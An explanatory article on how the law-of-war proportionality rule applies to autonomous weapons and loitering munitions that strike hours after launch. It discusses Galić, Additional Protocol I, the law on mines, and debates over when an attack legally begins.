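# Human responsibility for proportionality when autonomous weapons strike after launch

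## What does the proportionality rule ask, and why does a delay matter?

The proportionality rule in international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Someone has to make that comparison before the weapon strikes. Some weapons find their target seconds, hours or days after launch, so the person responsible must weigh the harm before anyone knows where or when the strike will happen.

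Suppose a commander wants to destroy a truck-mounted radar that guides enemy air-defence missiles. The truck is somewhere in farmland. An operator launches a loitering munition, an expendable flying weapon that waits over an area until it or its operator finds a target. This one finds the target itself, by detecting the radar's signal and diving on the source. The radar stays silent for two hours. Then its crew drives into a village, parks beside a row of houses and switches the radar on, and the munition strikes it there. The truck is still a lawful target in the village, but nobody weighed its destruction against the lives of the people in those houses. Whether the commander broke the law depends on what the proportionality rule required at launch.

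### The rule and whom it binds

The written proportionality rule is in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, although neither article uses the word "proportionality". Article 51(5)(b) prohibits attacks that may be expected to kill or injure civilians or damage civilian objects if that harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to refrain from launching it if it fails this test. An attack already under way must be stopped if it becomes apparent that it fails the test.

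By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. The proportionality rule still binds these states because it is also customary law, which arises from states' general practice and applies whether or not they have joined a treaty. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack*, found that state practice establishes the rule as custom in both international and internal wars. Charles Trumbull, a law professor who used to advise the US State Department, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that distinction and proportionality bind the United States as custom even though it never joined the Protocol.

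### The two sides of the balance

Incidental harm is one side of the balance. It means death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian objects caused by an attack aimed at a military target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, includes indirect harm. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, says that harm counts however late or far away it occurs, provided that the attack causes it and it was reasonably foreseeable. If the radar truck stops next to the village's electrical transformer and the strike cuts power to the water pump, the pump's failure counts along with the damaged houses.

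Military advantage is the other side of the comparison. The ICRC takes "concrete and direct" to mean a gain that is substantial and relatively close, which excludes speculative gains. How broadly to measure the gain has long been disputed. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several other states hold that it must be measured over an attack as a whole, not strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, so long as the whole is a finite event with defined limits, and its example comes close to the case of the radar truck. When a force sends autonomous loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system, it may value each strike by what that strike contributes to the assault. Destroying a truck that is worth little by itself may therefore count for a good deal if it opens a corridor for aircraft.

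Lives and corridors can't be measured in a common unit, and the Protocol sets no ratio between them. Much therefore depends on the person who decides and on the standard others later use to review the decision.

### The reasonable person in the commander's place

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, stated that standard in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003). Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, commanded the corps encircling Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994, and the court convicted him for a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. The judges' test for a disproportionate attack was whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, after sensible use of the information at hand, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties.

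This ties the review to the commander's own position but does not make the commander the only judge of it. The test covers both what the commander knew and what the commander should have known by making a reasonable effort to use the information available at the time. For example, a commander who never looks at a staff map that shows the village cannot plead ignorance of the village.

Proportionality is judged without hindsight. The rule compares "expected" harm with "anticipated" advantage, and the judges drew attention to both words. In the copy of the judgment kept by the National Security Archive, a research archive in Washington, the footnotes cite Germany's declaration on joining the Protocol in 1991 that a decision has to be judged on the information available at the time. Eight other states made similar declarations and no party objected. The footnotes also cite a Canadian military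 manual of 1992, under which reviewers should allow for the urgent and difficult circumstances in which commanders usually decide.

The exclusion of hindsight cuts both ways. Heavy civilian losses do not prove that an attack was unlawful, and an attack that kills no civilians may still have been unlawful if its planners had every reason to expect a massacre. Nor does a large military toll excuse an attack. In one shelling that the judges examined, half of the victims were soldiers. As the tribunal's own summary, the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), records, they still found that the attack, when planned, had clearly been expected to cause excessive civilian harm. (A criminal conviction takes more than this. The prosecution must also prove that the accused launched the attack wilfully and knew of the circumstances that pointed to excessive casualties.)

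For the radar truck, proportionality therefore depends on whether a reasonable person, two hours earlier, would have expected a strike among houses, not on the deaths that followed in the village. The judges in Galić had no reason to say how far ahead that person must look, or how much change that person must allow for. A mortar shell lands within a minute or so of being fired, so the circumstances are practically the same when the gunner decides and when the shell explodes.

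### Distinction and precautions

People often run proportionality together with two neighbouring duties, and the delay affects each of them differently.

The rule of distinction determines whether an attacker may aim at a person or thing at all. Article 48 of the Protocol requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military targets. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". According to the Galić judges, planners must first take all feasible steps to verify that the target is military, and only then ask whether the expected harm would be excessive. If the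 target turns out to be civilian, attacking it is prohibited and the question of excessive harm does not arise. The judges refused to read an exception for military necessity into the ban on attacking civilians.

The radar truck is a military objective by nature, meaning that it is military in itself. It remains one when driven into a village, so the delay can change only the balance between civilian harm and military gain, not the answer on distinction. Other targets can lose their military status during a delay. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while it is used that way. A weapon that strikes the vehicle an hour after that use ends destroys a civilian object, so the attack fails on distinction before proportionality is considered.

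Precautions in attack are practical steps the attacker must take to protect civilians, even when an attack appears proportionate. Article 57 requires constant care to spare them. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military.

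A proportionate attack can therefore still be unlawful. Suppose destroying the radar justified the expected harm in the village, but the commander also had a smaller warhead that would have destroyed the radar. The harm was not excessive, but the commander broke the duty to minimise it because some of it was avoidable.

### Launch, activation and the interval

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. The ICRC and the US Department of Defense use similar definitions, the latter in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). So do Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Usage elsewhere is looser. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026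 while an update of the directive was pending, says the term has no settled meaning.

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile, which is a pattern such as a radar signal or a vehicle's shape. It does not need artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts even landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons on this basis. Some loitering munitions qualify, including the one over the farmland, but a munition whose operator watches a video feed and picks out the truck does not.

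A lock-on-after-launch weapon is a missile fired before its own sensor has found the target. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that American policy classes these missiles as semi-autonomous because they are meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The ICRC also says that locking on to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. But the target can still move while the missile is in the air, so delay affects weapons that are not autonomous too. Trumbull makes the same point about long-range conventional weapons. Autonomy adds the possibility that the user does not know which object the weapon will hit, as well as not knowing exactly when or where.

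Launch is when the weapon leaves its launcher. Activation is when it becomes able to select and strike targets without further human action, which may be later than launch. An operator might steer a munition for half an hour and only then switch it to searching by itself. The interval is the time between a person's last decision to use the weapon and its strike. In the village example, the interval was a little over two hours. If the operator had approved the attack while looking at a live picture of the street, it would have been a few seconds, however long the munition had been in the air.

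### What can change in the meantime

Both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage of a strike can change between launch and impact. Trumbull gives the example of an autonomous weapon that loiters for 24 hours over 100 square miles (about 260 square kilometres) in search of enemy tanks. Civilians are unlikely to be near a tank in an open field where fighting is going on, but striking the same tank on a city street could harm far more of them, and an operator who is not monitoring the weapon may not learn of that danger before the explosion. The risk also depends on the time of day, since a road that is empty at three in the morning may be full of schoolchildren at eight.

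The expected military advantage can also shrink during a delay. The ICRC observes that the advantage an attacker may reasonably expect from destroying identical objects at different times depends on the wider military situation. Suppose the commander wanted the radar destroyed by two o'clock to clear the way for an air raid. Headquarters calls off the raid at one o'clock, but the munition is still circling and strikes at three. Destroying the truck still weakens the enemy's air defences, but most of the gain that justified the risk is gone, and the expected harm, once almost nothing, now extends to a row of occupied houses. A delay can also reduce the expected harm, if the villagers have fled, or increase the advantage, if the radar has begun guiding missiles at aircraft overhead.

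None of this by itself makes the attack unlawful. Trumbull stresses that the law requires reasonable, good-faith assessments, not certainty, and that commanders have always acted on incomplete information. For Bruun and colleagues, the difference from traditional weapons is timing: people can make parts of the decision to use force further in advance because the surroundings help trigger the strike. The earlier commanders judge proportionality, the more they must rely on a forecast rather than on what they can see.

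The reasonable-person test still applies to a forecast. Crews move mobile radars to avoid being found, and a commander who hunts them knows that, so the radar's move into the village is hard to excuse as bad luck. If the village lay inside the munition's search area, a reasonable person in the commander's place would have taken into account a possible strike there and the people likely to be at home.

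## What happens between launch and strike?

How far ahead a commander must look depends on which decisions people make before launch and which they leave to the weapon. To attack the radar truck, an operator could fire a missile at that particular truck, send a weapon to look for any vehicle of the same type, or put a loitering munition over the farmland to wait for a radar signal. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) compares real weapons that work in these ways, drawing mainly on what manufacturers and the press have published.

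### A missile fired at one chosen radar

The AGM-88 HARM, an American missile, homes in on radar signals. Before firing it at the truck, people have to find the truck's radar, establish that it is hostile and choose it as the target. According to *CCW GGE.1 2019 WP.5* (2019), a US working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, such a missile's sensors pick up radar signals after launch, and its computer compares them with a stored library of signatures. When the computer finds a match, the missile steers itself to the air-defence system that the operator meant to hit.

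The operator has chosen the target, which also sets the approximate place and time of the strike. According to Sari, a HARM missile used this way can refine its point of impact but does not choose between possible targets.

A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers about 40 kilometres in a minute, so if a commander looks at the field around the radar truck before giving the order, the picture has little time to go out of date. The short flight also leaves little time to reconsider. A "fire and forget" missile needs nothing more from its operator after launch, and the operator cannot call it back if it has no data link. The missile will still come down somewhere if the radar's crew switch the set off and it loses the signal it was following.

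### A weapon sent to find a type of target

The SPICE-250, a guided munition made by the Israeli company Rafael, finds its target with a camera and automatic target recognition software. According to Rafael's published account, which Sari summarises, the software is trained before the strike to recognise a type of target. As the weapon nears the target area, it searches the camera's picture for matching objects and homes in on its target, either by itself or with a person supervising.

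In standard use this is still close to the HARM. The pilot selects a target type and also allocates a particular target to each weapon. The two differ when the weapon arrives and its allocated target has gone. In 2019 Rafael left it to each user's policy and rules of engagement whether the weapon may then attack something else, so the user decides how much of the choice of target to leave to the machine. Rafael also mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade.

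Sari models a hypothetical weapon that extends the SPICE-250's autonomy. It looks for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown at launch. People approve those target types, build the target profiles, and set how close a match must be and which targets come first. The weapon then searches the area, classifies what it detects, ranks the matches, tracks one and confirms it before striking. The model does not describe anything the SPICE-250 has done in combat.

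A commander who orders that attack can study a map of the area but cannot inspect the target's surroundings, because the weapon has not yet selected a target. It might find the radar truck in its field, or another truck of the same model parked in the village.

Recognition by camera adds a further problem because a camera has only appearances to go on, whereas a radar's transmissions are part of what makes it a military radar. Sari calls the learned visual features proxies for the legally relevant ones, and the reliability of a match depends on how closely the two correspond. A stricter threshold for a match makes the weapon miss more real targets, and a looser one makes it accept more lookalikes, perhaps a lorry with a tall mast. The threshold applies only to recognising the vehicle and does not reflect how many people are standing beside it.

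Whether anyone can stop the attack depends on the mode. A supervisor with a working data link can call it off. In the autonomous mode, nobody has to see what the weapon has matched as its target before it strikes, so the time between the last human judgement and the strike may be the whole flight. Even that may be fairly short. A bomb that glides 100 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour is in the air for just under seven minutes.

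### A loitering munition that waits for a signal

The Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries, can fly for much longer before it strikes. It is a loitering munition for destroying air-defence radars, and its users can launch it without knowing where any radar is. Before launch, they choose an area for it to patrol and load a library of hostile radar signatures. The munition flies to the area and circles, searching for radar emissions. When it detects one that matches the library, it dives on the source without human confirmation. According to a Brookings analysis that Sari cites, it can search for 2.5 hours and has a range of more than 300 miles (about 480 kilometres).

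The HARM and the Harpy both follow radar signals, but they differ in what the user chooses before launch. The HARM's user chooses a particular radar, while the Harpy's user chooses an area and a list of signatures, and the munition's software determines which radar it hits, where and when. Because the Harpy needs no further human action after launch, the interval between launch and strike can last as long as the flight. That is easily long enough to include the two hours that the radar truck was silent before it drove into the village.

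The Harpy automatically aborts its attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. This does not protect a family living next to a radar that is still transmitting, because the signal indicates the radar's type and direction but not whether there are houses nearby. An operator who learned of the family would need some other way to stop the munition.

Most newer loitering munitions let an operator call off a strike after launch, at least on paper. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions from public sources. Manufacturers advertise most of these as having a two-way data link and an operator who must authorise each strike and can call it off if conditions change. Approval this late leaves only a few seconds before the strike. Bode and Watts set the Harpy, an older design, apart from the rest because it lacks this late approval.

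### How far things move in the meantime

A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 830 metres during a one-minute flight and 300 kilometres during a six-hour one. Bode and Watts's *Loitering munitions* (2023), a shorter article based on their study, reports that the endurance of current munitions designed to attack people ranges from 15 minutes to six hours.

| Time since the last human decision | Truck at 50 km/h | Person walking at 5 km/h | Area the truck could have reached |
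|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 830 m | 83 m | 2 km² |
| 15 minutes | 12.5 km | 1.25 km | 490 km² |
| 2.5 hours (Harpy) | 125 km | 12.5 km | 49,000 km² |
| 6 hours | 300 km | 30 km | 283,000 km² |

The last column assumes that the truck can drive in a straight line in any direction. Real terrain and roads would make the areas smaller, but the pattern would be the same. The area grows with the square of the time, so the six-hour area is about 130,000 times the one-minute area and nearly the size of Italy.

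The loitering munitions in Bode and Watts's anti-personnel group have ranges of five to 50 kilometres, which limits the area they can search. For a weapon that stays inside a fixed area, it makes sense to ask who could enter during the search. A vehicle doing 50 kilometres an hour crosses a box 10 kilometres wide in 12 minutes, so the traffic could change completely a dozen times during a 2.5-hour search. A photograph taken at launch would be a poor guide to who is on the road at the end, but it would still show where the houses are. A commander can therefore know a good deal in advance about buildings, but much less about people and vehicles.

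Short flights reduce the risk that someone will move into danger after launch, but do not eliminate it. In one minute a person can walk 83 metres, which may be enough to take them from a safe distance to the side of the targeted truck.

### Who selected the target?

By 2021 the UN talks had gone on for seven years without an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) thought the lack of one had hampered them. Everyone agrees that an autonomous weapon selects its targets, but they disagree about what selecting involves, so lock-on-after-launch missiles are among the weapons that are hard to classify.

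If selecting a target means picking out the object, a person who fires a HARM at a known radar has already selected it. But in 2015, according to Sari, the ICRC took selecting to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and by that definition a homing missile does much of the selecting itself. The ICRC's current definition avoids this result by making an exception for locking on to a pre-defined target. "Pre-defined" has to mean a particular object here, because the ICRC considers a weapon autonomous when a general target profile triggers its strike.

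The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether an operator selected the individual target or "specific target group". In the Department of Defense's directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who sends a weapon after that formation has therefore selected its targets, while one who sends it after any tank of a given model in the valley has not, however precise the description.

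The directive also requires crews to fire lock-on-after-launch missiles in a way that maximises the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the space it can search, when it switches on. After a one-minute flight, the moving truck could be anywhere in a circle 1.7 kilometres across, and after ten minutes, in one nearly 17 kilometres across. The wider the basket has to be, the more likely it is to also contain another vehicle that looks the same to the seeker.

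Meeting the condition depends more on how people use a missile than on how engineers built it. A crew might meet it after a long flight over open sea but not after a short flight to a busy road. Sari draws the same conclusion. If a crew widens the release settings so that the seeker may lock on to any member of a class within a search area, the missile begins to resemble a weapon sent to find a type of target, so the same missile could be semi-autonomous in one launch and autonomous in another.

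States have argued about where to draw this line. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society bulletin on the UN talks, describes the word "identify" as one of the most debated points of the September 2025 session. The draft under discussion referred to weapons that "select and engage" a target. According to Sari, many delegations thought that "select" already covered identifying and that a shorter formula left fewer loopholes. Others wanted to add "identify" because they feared that omitting it would blur the boundary with weapons outside the talks. The next draft restored the word, but some delegations still worried that the definition would cover existing homing and fire-and-forget missiles. The June 2026 draft excludes weapons when the people behind the attack have determined the specific target or target group.

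Whether a weapon is labelled semi-autonomous or autonomous matters less for proportionality than the dispute over the label might suggest. The label shows whether a person chose the target, which helps because that person can look at what surrounds it. But it doesn't show whether those surroundings will change before the strike. A semi-autonomous missile can still arrive after a bus has pulled up beside its target, while an autonomous loitering munition may strike within seconds of activation, before anything has changed.

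### What is known from use

Most autonomous weapons now in service require little foresight from their users. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them only against incoming missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Many stay in one place, and in almost all cases an operator watches in real time and can intervene. The best-known example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since 1980. Mines are the major exception, because armies have used them with far fewer restrictions. The ICRC also sees armed forces moving towards using autonomous weapons, including offensive ones such as loitering munitions, against a wider range of targets and in more situations.

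Bode and Watts's catalogue partly supports that concern. Of its 24 munitions, 14 have target profiles for attacking people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. At least 16 states had acquired the munitions in the catalogue. The number of states producing loitering munitions rose from fewer than ten in 2017 to nearly 24 by mid-2022. These figures are better evidence of what companies offer than of how armies use it, because an operator may approve every strike by a munition advertised for populated areas, or an army may never use it there.

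The best-known claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN Panel of Experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had attacked retreating opponents a year earlier. The weapons it described included the Kargu-2, a loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. Bode and Watts quote the panel as saying that the munitions were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The panel called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

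STM denied it, saying that the operator performs the Kargu-2's missions in full. Bode and Watts found that before the UN report, the company had advertised both autonomous and manual modes, along with deep-learning algorithms. The advertising makes the denial less convincing as a description of what the munition could do, but it does not show which mode anyone used in Libya.

The panel's wording leaves unclear how the target was chosen. A munition can attack without a data link because its software picks the target, or because an operator picked the target before the link ended. A HARM fired at a known radar, for example, needs no link. Sari adds that even if the panel was right, its account does not establish that the munition did the earlier work of developing and validating targets. The Libyan case is reasonable evidence that an army had a weapon capable of attacking without supervision,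 but weak evidence that such a weapon chose whom to attack.

Loitering munitions also played a notable part in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the second of the three conflicts that Bode and Watts examined. Their role there shows that they matter militarily, but not how much autonomy their users allowed them. Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether any force has fielded even the Harpy, the standard example of an autonomous weapon, in an autonomous mode.

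In Ukraine, the third conflict they studied, the evidence up to early 2023 suggested that humans were approving strikes but that more autonomy was technically possible. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two munitions in the catalogue, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3. But the head of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade munitions, said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

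Both sides in Ukraine have fitted small attack drones with machine guidance for the final approach, largely because jamming tends to cut the radio link as a drone nears its target. The pilot marks an object on the video picture, and software tracks it and steers the drone to it. Used this way, the drone resembles a small lock-on-after-launch missile. A person has chosen the object after seeing it and at least some of its surroundings, and the strike may follow within seconds. But if the link is lost, the pilot cannot call the drone off when a civilian steps into view. The arrangement would be fundamentally different if the software also chose the object, and an outside observer might never notice the difference.

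### Whether a person approved the strike

Open sources can establish that a weapon was used and often what it hit, but seldom who or what selected the target. Footage of a drone diving on a vehicle looks much the same whether a pilot or the software marked the vehicle. Wreckage may include a camera and a processor, which indicate what the weapon was capable of but not which setting was chosen for that flight.

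Much of the published technical information comes from manufacturers, who have reasons to stress autonomy to one audience and human control to another, as STM's two descriptions of the Kargu-2 illustrate. Bode and Watts treat this as a basic limit on their findings and urge states to release more information about how operators control these weapons and how they are trained.

Proof that an operator approved a strike would only partly settle the question of proportionality. Bode and Watts warn that operators under stress may trust a system's suggestion uncritically, or know too little about the scene to doubt it. An operator who presses a button two seconds after a box appears around a truck has approved the strike, but may not have looked at the houses. To find out whether the operator did, an investigator would need the munition's settings, the data-link log, the video as the operator saw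 it and the orders the operator was following. If those records exist, the force that launched the weapon usually holds them.

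## When does the attack begin in law?

Even with complete records of a strike, an investigator would still have to decide when the attack began. Suppose the records for the radar truck show that the commander studied the farmland before activation and found nobody living near the truck's likely hiding places, and that nobody was watching two hours later when the truck parked beside a row of houses. If the attack began at activation, the investigator reviews the commander's judgment on the information available then. If it began when the munition dived, the relevant facts include the houses, which nobody had weighed.

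The starting point also affects which duty applies between a weapon's release and its strike, the duty not to launch a disproportionate attack or the duty to cancel or suspend one already under way. Lawyers disagree about whether a munition circling over farmland is a planned attack or one in progress.

### The definition in Article 49

Under Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, attacks are "acts of violence" against an enemy, and defensive acts count as well as offensive ones. *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a reference page from the NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre CCDCOE, explains that some rules of the law of war limit every military operation, but much of the protection for civilians comes from rules that apply only to attacks.

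The article does not mention when an attack starts or ends. Case law collected by the Case Matrix Network, which supports the prosecution of international crimes, includes two more detailed descriptions. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocols describes an attack as a specific military operation limited in time and place, and the Yugoslavia tribunal described it as a course of conduct involving acts of violence. Both can cover more than a single explosion, but neither identifies when an attack begins. Customary law gives states outside the Protocol little guidance. The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict* notes that the ICRC's large study of custom did not explicitly consider the definition, and doubts whether a customary one exists.

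In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2021 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac write that an attack might legally begin when someone programs the target profile, when someone activates the weapon, or when the weapon reaches its area and starts searching. They suggest choosing among these by asking either when a person or object comes into direct danger or which specific human act sets the attack off.

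When they wrote, states had yet to discuss the matter in detail at the UN talks, and it remains unsettled. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador chairing the talks in 2025, asked whether people could, at least in some situations, exercise judgment and control before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. *The Interpretation and Application of International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 background paper by Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), surveyed the public views of states and experts. Goussac and Pacholska found that all of them accept that the law of war applies to these weapons, but that their views otherwise still diverge and are hard to compare, and that few people have examined some of the rules closely.

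### The case for activation

The ICRC considers it a separate attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a particular person or object, and holds that each attack began when a human activated the weapon. It acknowledges that others disagree.

The ICRC's main reason is that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. After activation, the weapon selects and strikes targets without them, so they have to make that judgment beforehand. On this reasoning, the attack must start early enough for their judgment to count.

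Sari objects that the insistence on dating the attack from activation comes from the belief that humans must make every legal assessment, and that nothing in targeting law itself requires it. A person who thinks software may perform part of the assessment need not date the attack so early. But the argument for activation has force for proportionality, because Sari also accepts that current AI systems cannot make the contextual, value-based judgments that the rule requires. Unless a person looks again before the strike, activation is the last point at which anyone capable of those judgments is involved.

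A test based on direct danger can give a similar answer for a different reason. Boulanin and colleagues note that once a weapon starts comparing sensor readings with its target profile, everyone and everything in its search area is potentially in danger. By this test, the farmers working near the radar truck come under attack when the munition starts searching, although they may never learn that it was overhead. But the test could also place the start of the attack later, when the weapon identifies a possible target or selects one to strike.

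A weapon can also be activated before it starts searching for targets. A Harpy needs no further human action after launch, so under the ICRC's definition its attacks begin at launch, even if it then flies for half an hour to reach its patrol area. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon activated outside its operating area may be an exception. Whether the attack begins at launch or at the start of the search hardly matters for a munition with no data link, because nobody can learn anything from it or stop it during the flight. If the munition has a link, its arrival is a natural time for the operator to check the area again.

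Even if an attack legally begins when the weapon is activated, later changes still matter. The ICRC expects the user to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes before the strike, and requires whatever the weapon hits to be a military objective at that time. A commander could not defend the strike in the village by saying that the truck was in a field when the attack legally began.

### What the law on mines supports

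The ICRC's second argument relies on Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps under the same UN convention as the talks on autonomous weapons. A mine works much like an autonomous weapon, since a soldier sets it and a vehicle or person triggers it, perhaps days later.

Article 3(8) prohibits the indiscriminate use of mines and defines such use as "any placement" that fails one of several tests. One test repeats the proportionality rule almost word for word, so an army may not place a mine if it expects excessive civilian harm. Article 3(11) requires effective advance warning of any emplacement that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. In Additional Protocol I, the equivalent duty applies to attacks.

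A soldier who lays an anti-vehicle mine on Monday must therefore judge proportionality that day, even if the first enemy lorry arrives on Thursday. Nobody knows on Monday which lorry will set off the mine or who will be walking beside it. This requirement is good evidence that states think proportionality can be judged before the time and the victim are known, and that they are willing to make that judgment a legal duty.

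The mines protocol is weak evidence of what "attack" means. Its drafters borrowed from Additional Protocol I but wrote "use" and "placement" where the earlier treaty has "attack". Boulanin and colleagues think this could mean that the drafters treated using a mine as equivalent to attacking. They also think that activating an autonomous weapon is probably the closest match to placing a mine. But the drafters might equally have written a special rule because they doubted that laying a mine was an attack. The borrowed wording proves little either way, because the two treaties bind different states. The United States, for example, joined the mines protocol but not Additional Protocol I.

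The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I adds to the doubt because its discussion of mines links an attack to direct danger, which could arise when a soldier lays the mine or when somebody approaches it. According to Sari, the legal scholar Diego Mauri relied on what the commentary says about mine-laying to conclude that a weapon attacks "when it releases force" against a selected target. Lawyers have used the law on mines to support both the earlier and the later moment.

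A mine stays where soldiers put it, so they can look at the road and the nearby houses before arming it. Sari stresses that a Harpy, by contrast, actively searches for targets that nobody knew about. A commander who activates one makes the judgment at the same stage as a soldier laying a mine, but for a much larger area and with less idea of where the explosion will be. Even for mines, states did not rely on that judgment alone, and the 1996 treaty also requires measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active.

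### The case for the strike

Mauri's reading stays close to the ordinary meaning of Article 49. A munition circling over a field has not yet done violence to anyone, and never will if it runs out of fuel without finding a radar. The ICRC's approach is harder to apply to this case because it identifies each attack by the object that the weapon selects and strikes. If the munition finds nothing, it is unclear whether an attack has taken place.

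Sari reaches a similar result for proportionality, but starts from the duty to verify targets. That duty applies to the particular object a force will attack, and knowing that air-defence radars are lawful targets in general does not establish that the object ahead is one. He argues that the proportionality rule likewise applies only once there is a specific target, because neither side of the balance can be assessed without knowing what the target is, what it does, where it is and what surrounds it. If the weapon chooses the target, the rule therefore applies only after activation.

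The United States also questioned whether activating a weapon begins an attack, but it did not say that the attack begins with the strike. Its 2019 working paper, as quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, says that "the mere activation of a weapon system might not constitute an 'attack' at all" and that a single firing might be only one part of an attack.

If the attack begins later, information about the surroundings is more accurate, but there may be no human to assess it. Jonathan Kwik, another legal scholar whom Sari cites, thinks much of the disagreement about whether autonomous weapons are lawful comes from different views of how much an "attack" covers. On the narrowest view, each firing is a separate attack, which Kwik says would essentially rule out autonomous systems. This follows if each attack also requires a new human judgment, because every firing without one would be unlawful.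 Sari avoids that conclusion by allowing machines to carry out some of the legal duties.

A commander remains responsible for activating a weapon even if the attack legally begins only at the strike. Article 57 applies to people who plan or decide upon an attack, and planning comes before the attack. Boulanin and colleagues say more generally that the law covers conduct before, during and after an attack. Sari also says that planners remain bound even though they cannot complete some of their duties before activation. A commander who activates a munition over crowded streets and expects a massacre has made an unlawful decision on either reading of when the attack begins.

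When the attack begins matters more if command changes hands. Suppose the commander who activated the munition goes off duty after an hour and a second officer takes over. If the attack began at activation, the first commander decided on it, and the second must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. If it begins with the strike, there is a stronger argument that the second officer also decides upon the attack by letting the search continue. That officer would then have to assess the attack afresh, even if no new information suggested that the harm would be excessive.

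When the attack begins also matters for any rule about how recent the human judgment must be. Boulanin and colleagues report that the chair of the UN talks summarised states' views in 2020 as requiring human judgment "reasonably temporally proximate to an attack". If the attack starts at activation, a judgment made just before activation meets this requirement however long the munition then circles, but if it starts with the strike, the same judgment may be six hours old by then. States that want the requirement to ensure that judgments rest on recent information need to measure the time between the judgment and the strike, whichever event they call the start of the attack.

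### Weapons that strike more than once

A drone with four small missiles could destroy four radars in one flight. On the ICRC's reading, a person who activates the drone begins up to four attacks at once, although the last missile may hit its target hours after the first. Two missiles fired together at one radar count as a single attack.

The alternative is to treat everything the drone does after activation as one attack. The ICRC considers and rejects this view, while the American remark about a single firing does not rule it out. The commentary's phrase about a military operation limited in time and place fits it fairly well, if the operation does have such limits.

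Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single objective. Boulanin and colleagues think it is unsettled how this rule applies to target profiles. It might prevent a force from programming one weapon to hit several distinct targets without further human authorisation, or it might allow this when the targets form part of a larger, coherent military objective.

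Changes during the flight can also make it unclear whether a new attack has begun. Suppose the operator pauses the search while a column of refugees crosses the area, then resumes it 20 minutes later. This looks like one suspended attack. If the operator also changes the target profile from radars to missile launchers, it looks more like a new one. Boulanin and colleagues say that a new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, whereas a suspended one may not. Relying on that distinction would be unwise, because the operator paused when civilians moved into danger and the duty to cancel still applies after the pause. Someone should therefore check where the civilians went before the drone resumes its search.

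### An attack "as a whole"

The view that military advantage must be measured over an attack "as a whole" predates the debate about autonomous weapons. The ICRC lists ten states that have declared this view, including Canada, Italy and Spain, and also cites the American law of war manual. The rule makes sense for an ordinary air raid, where one aircraft may destroy a minor radar so that others can reach a major target.

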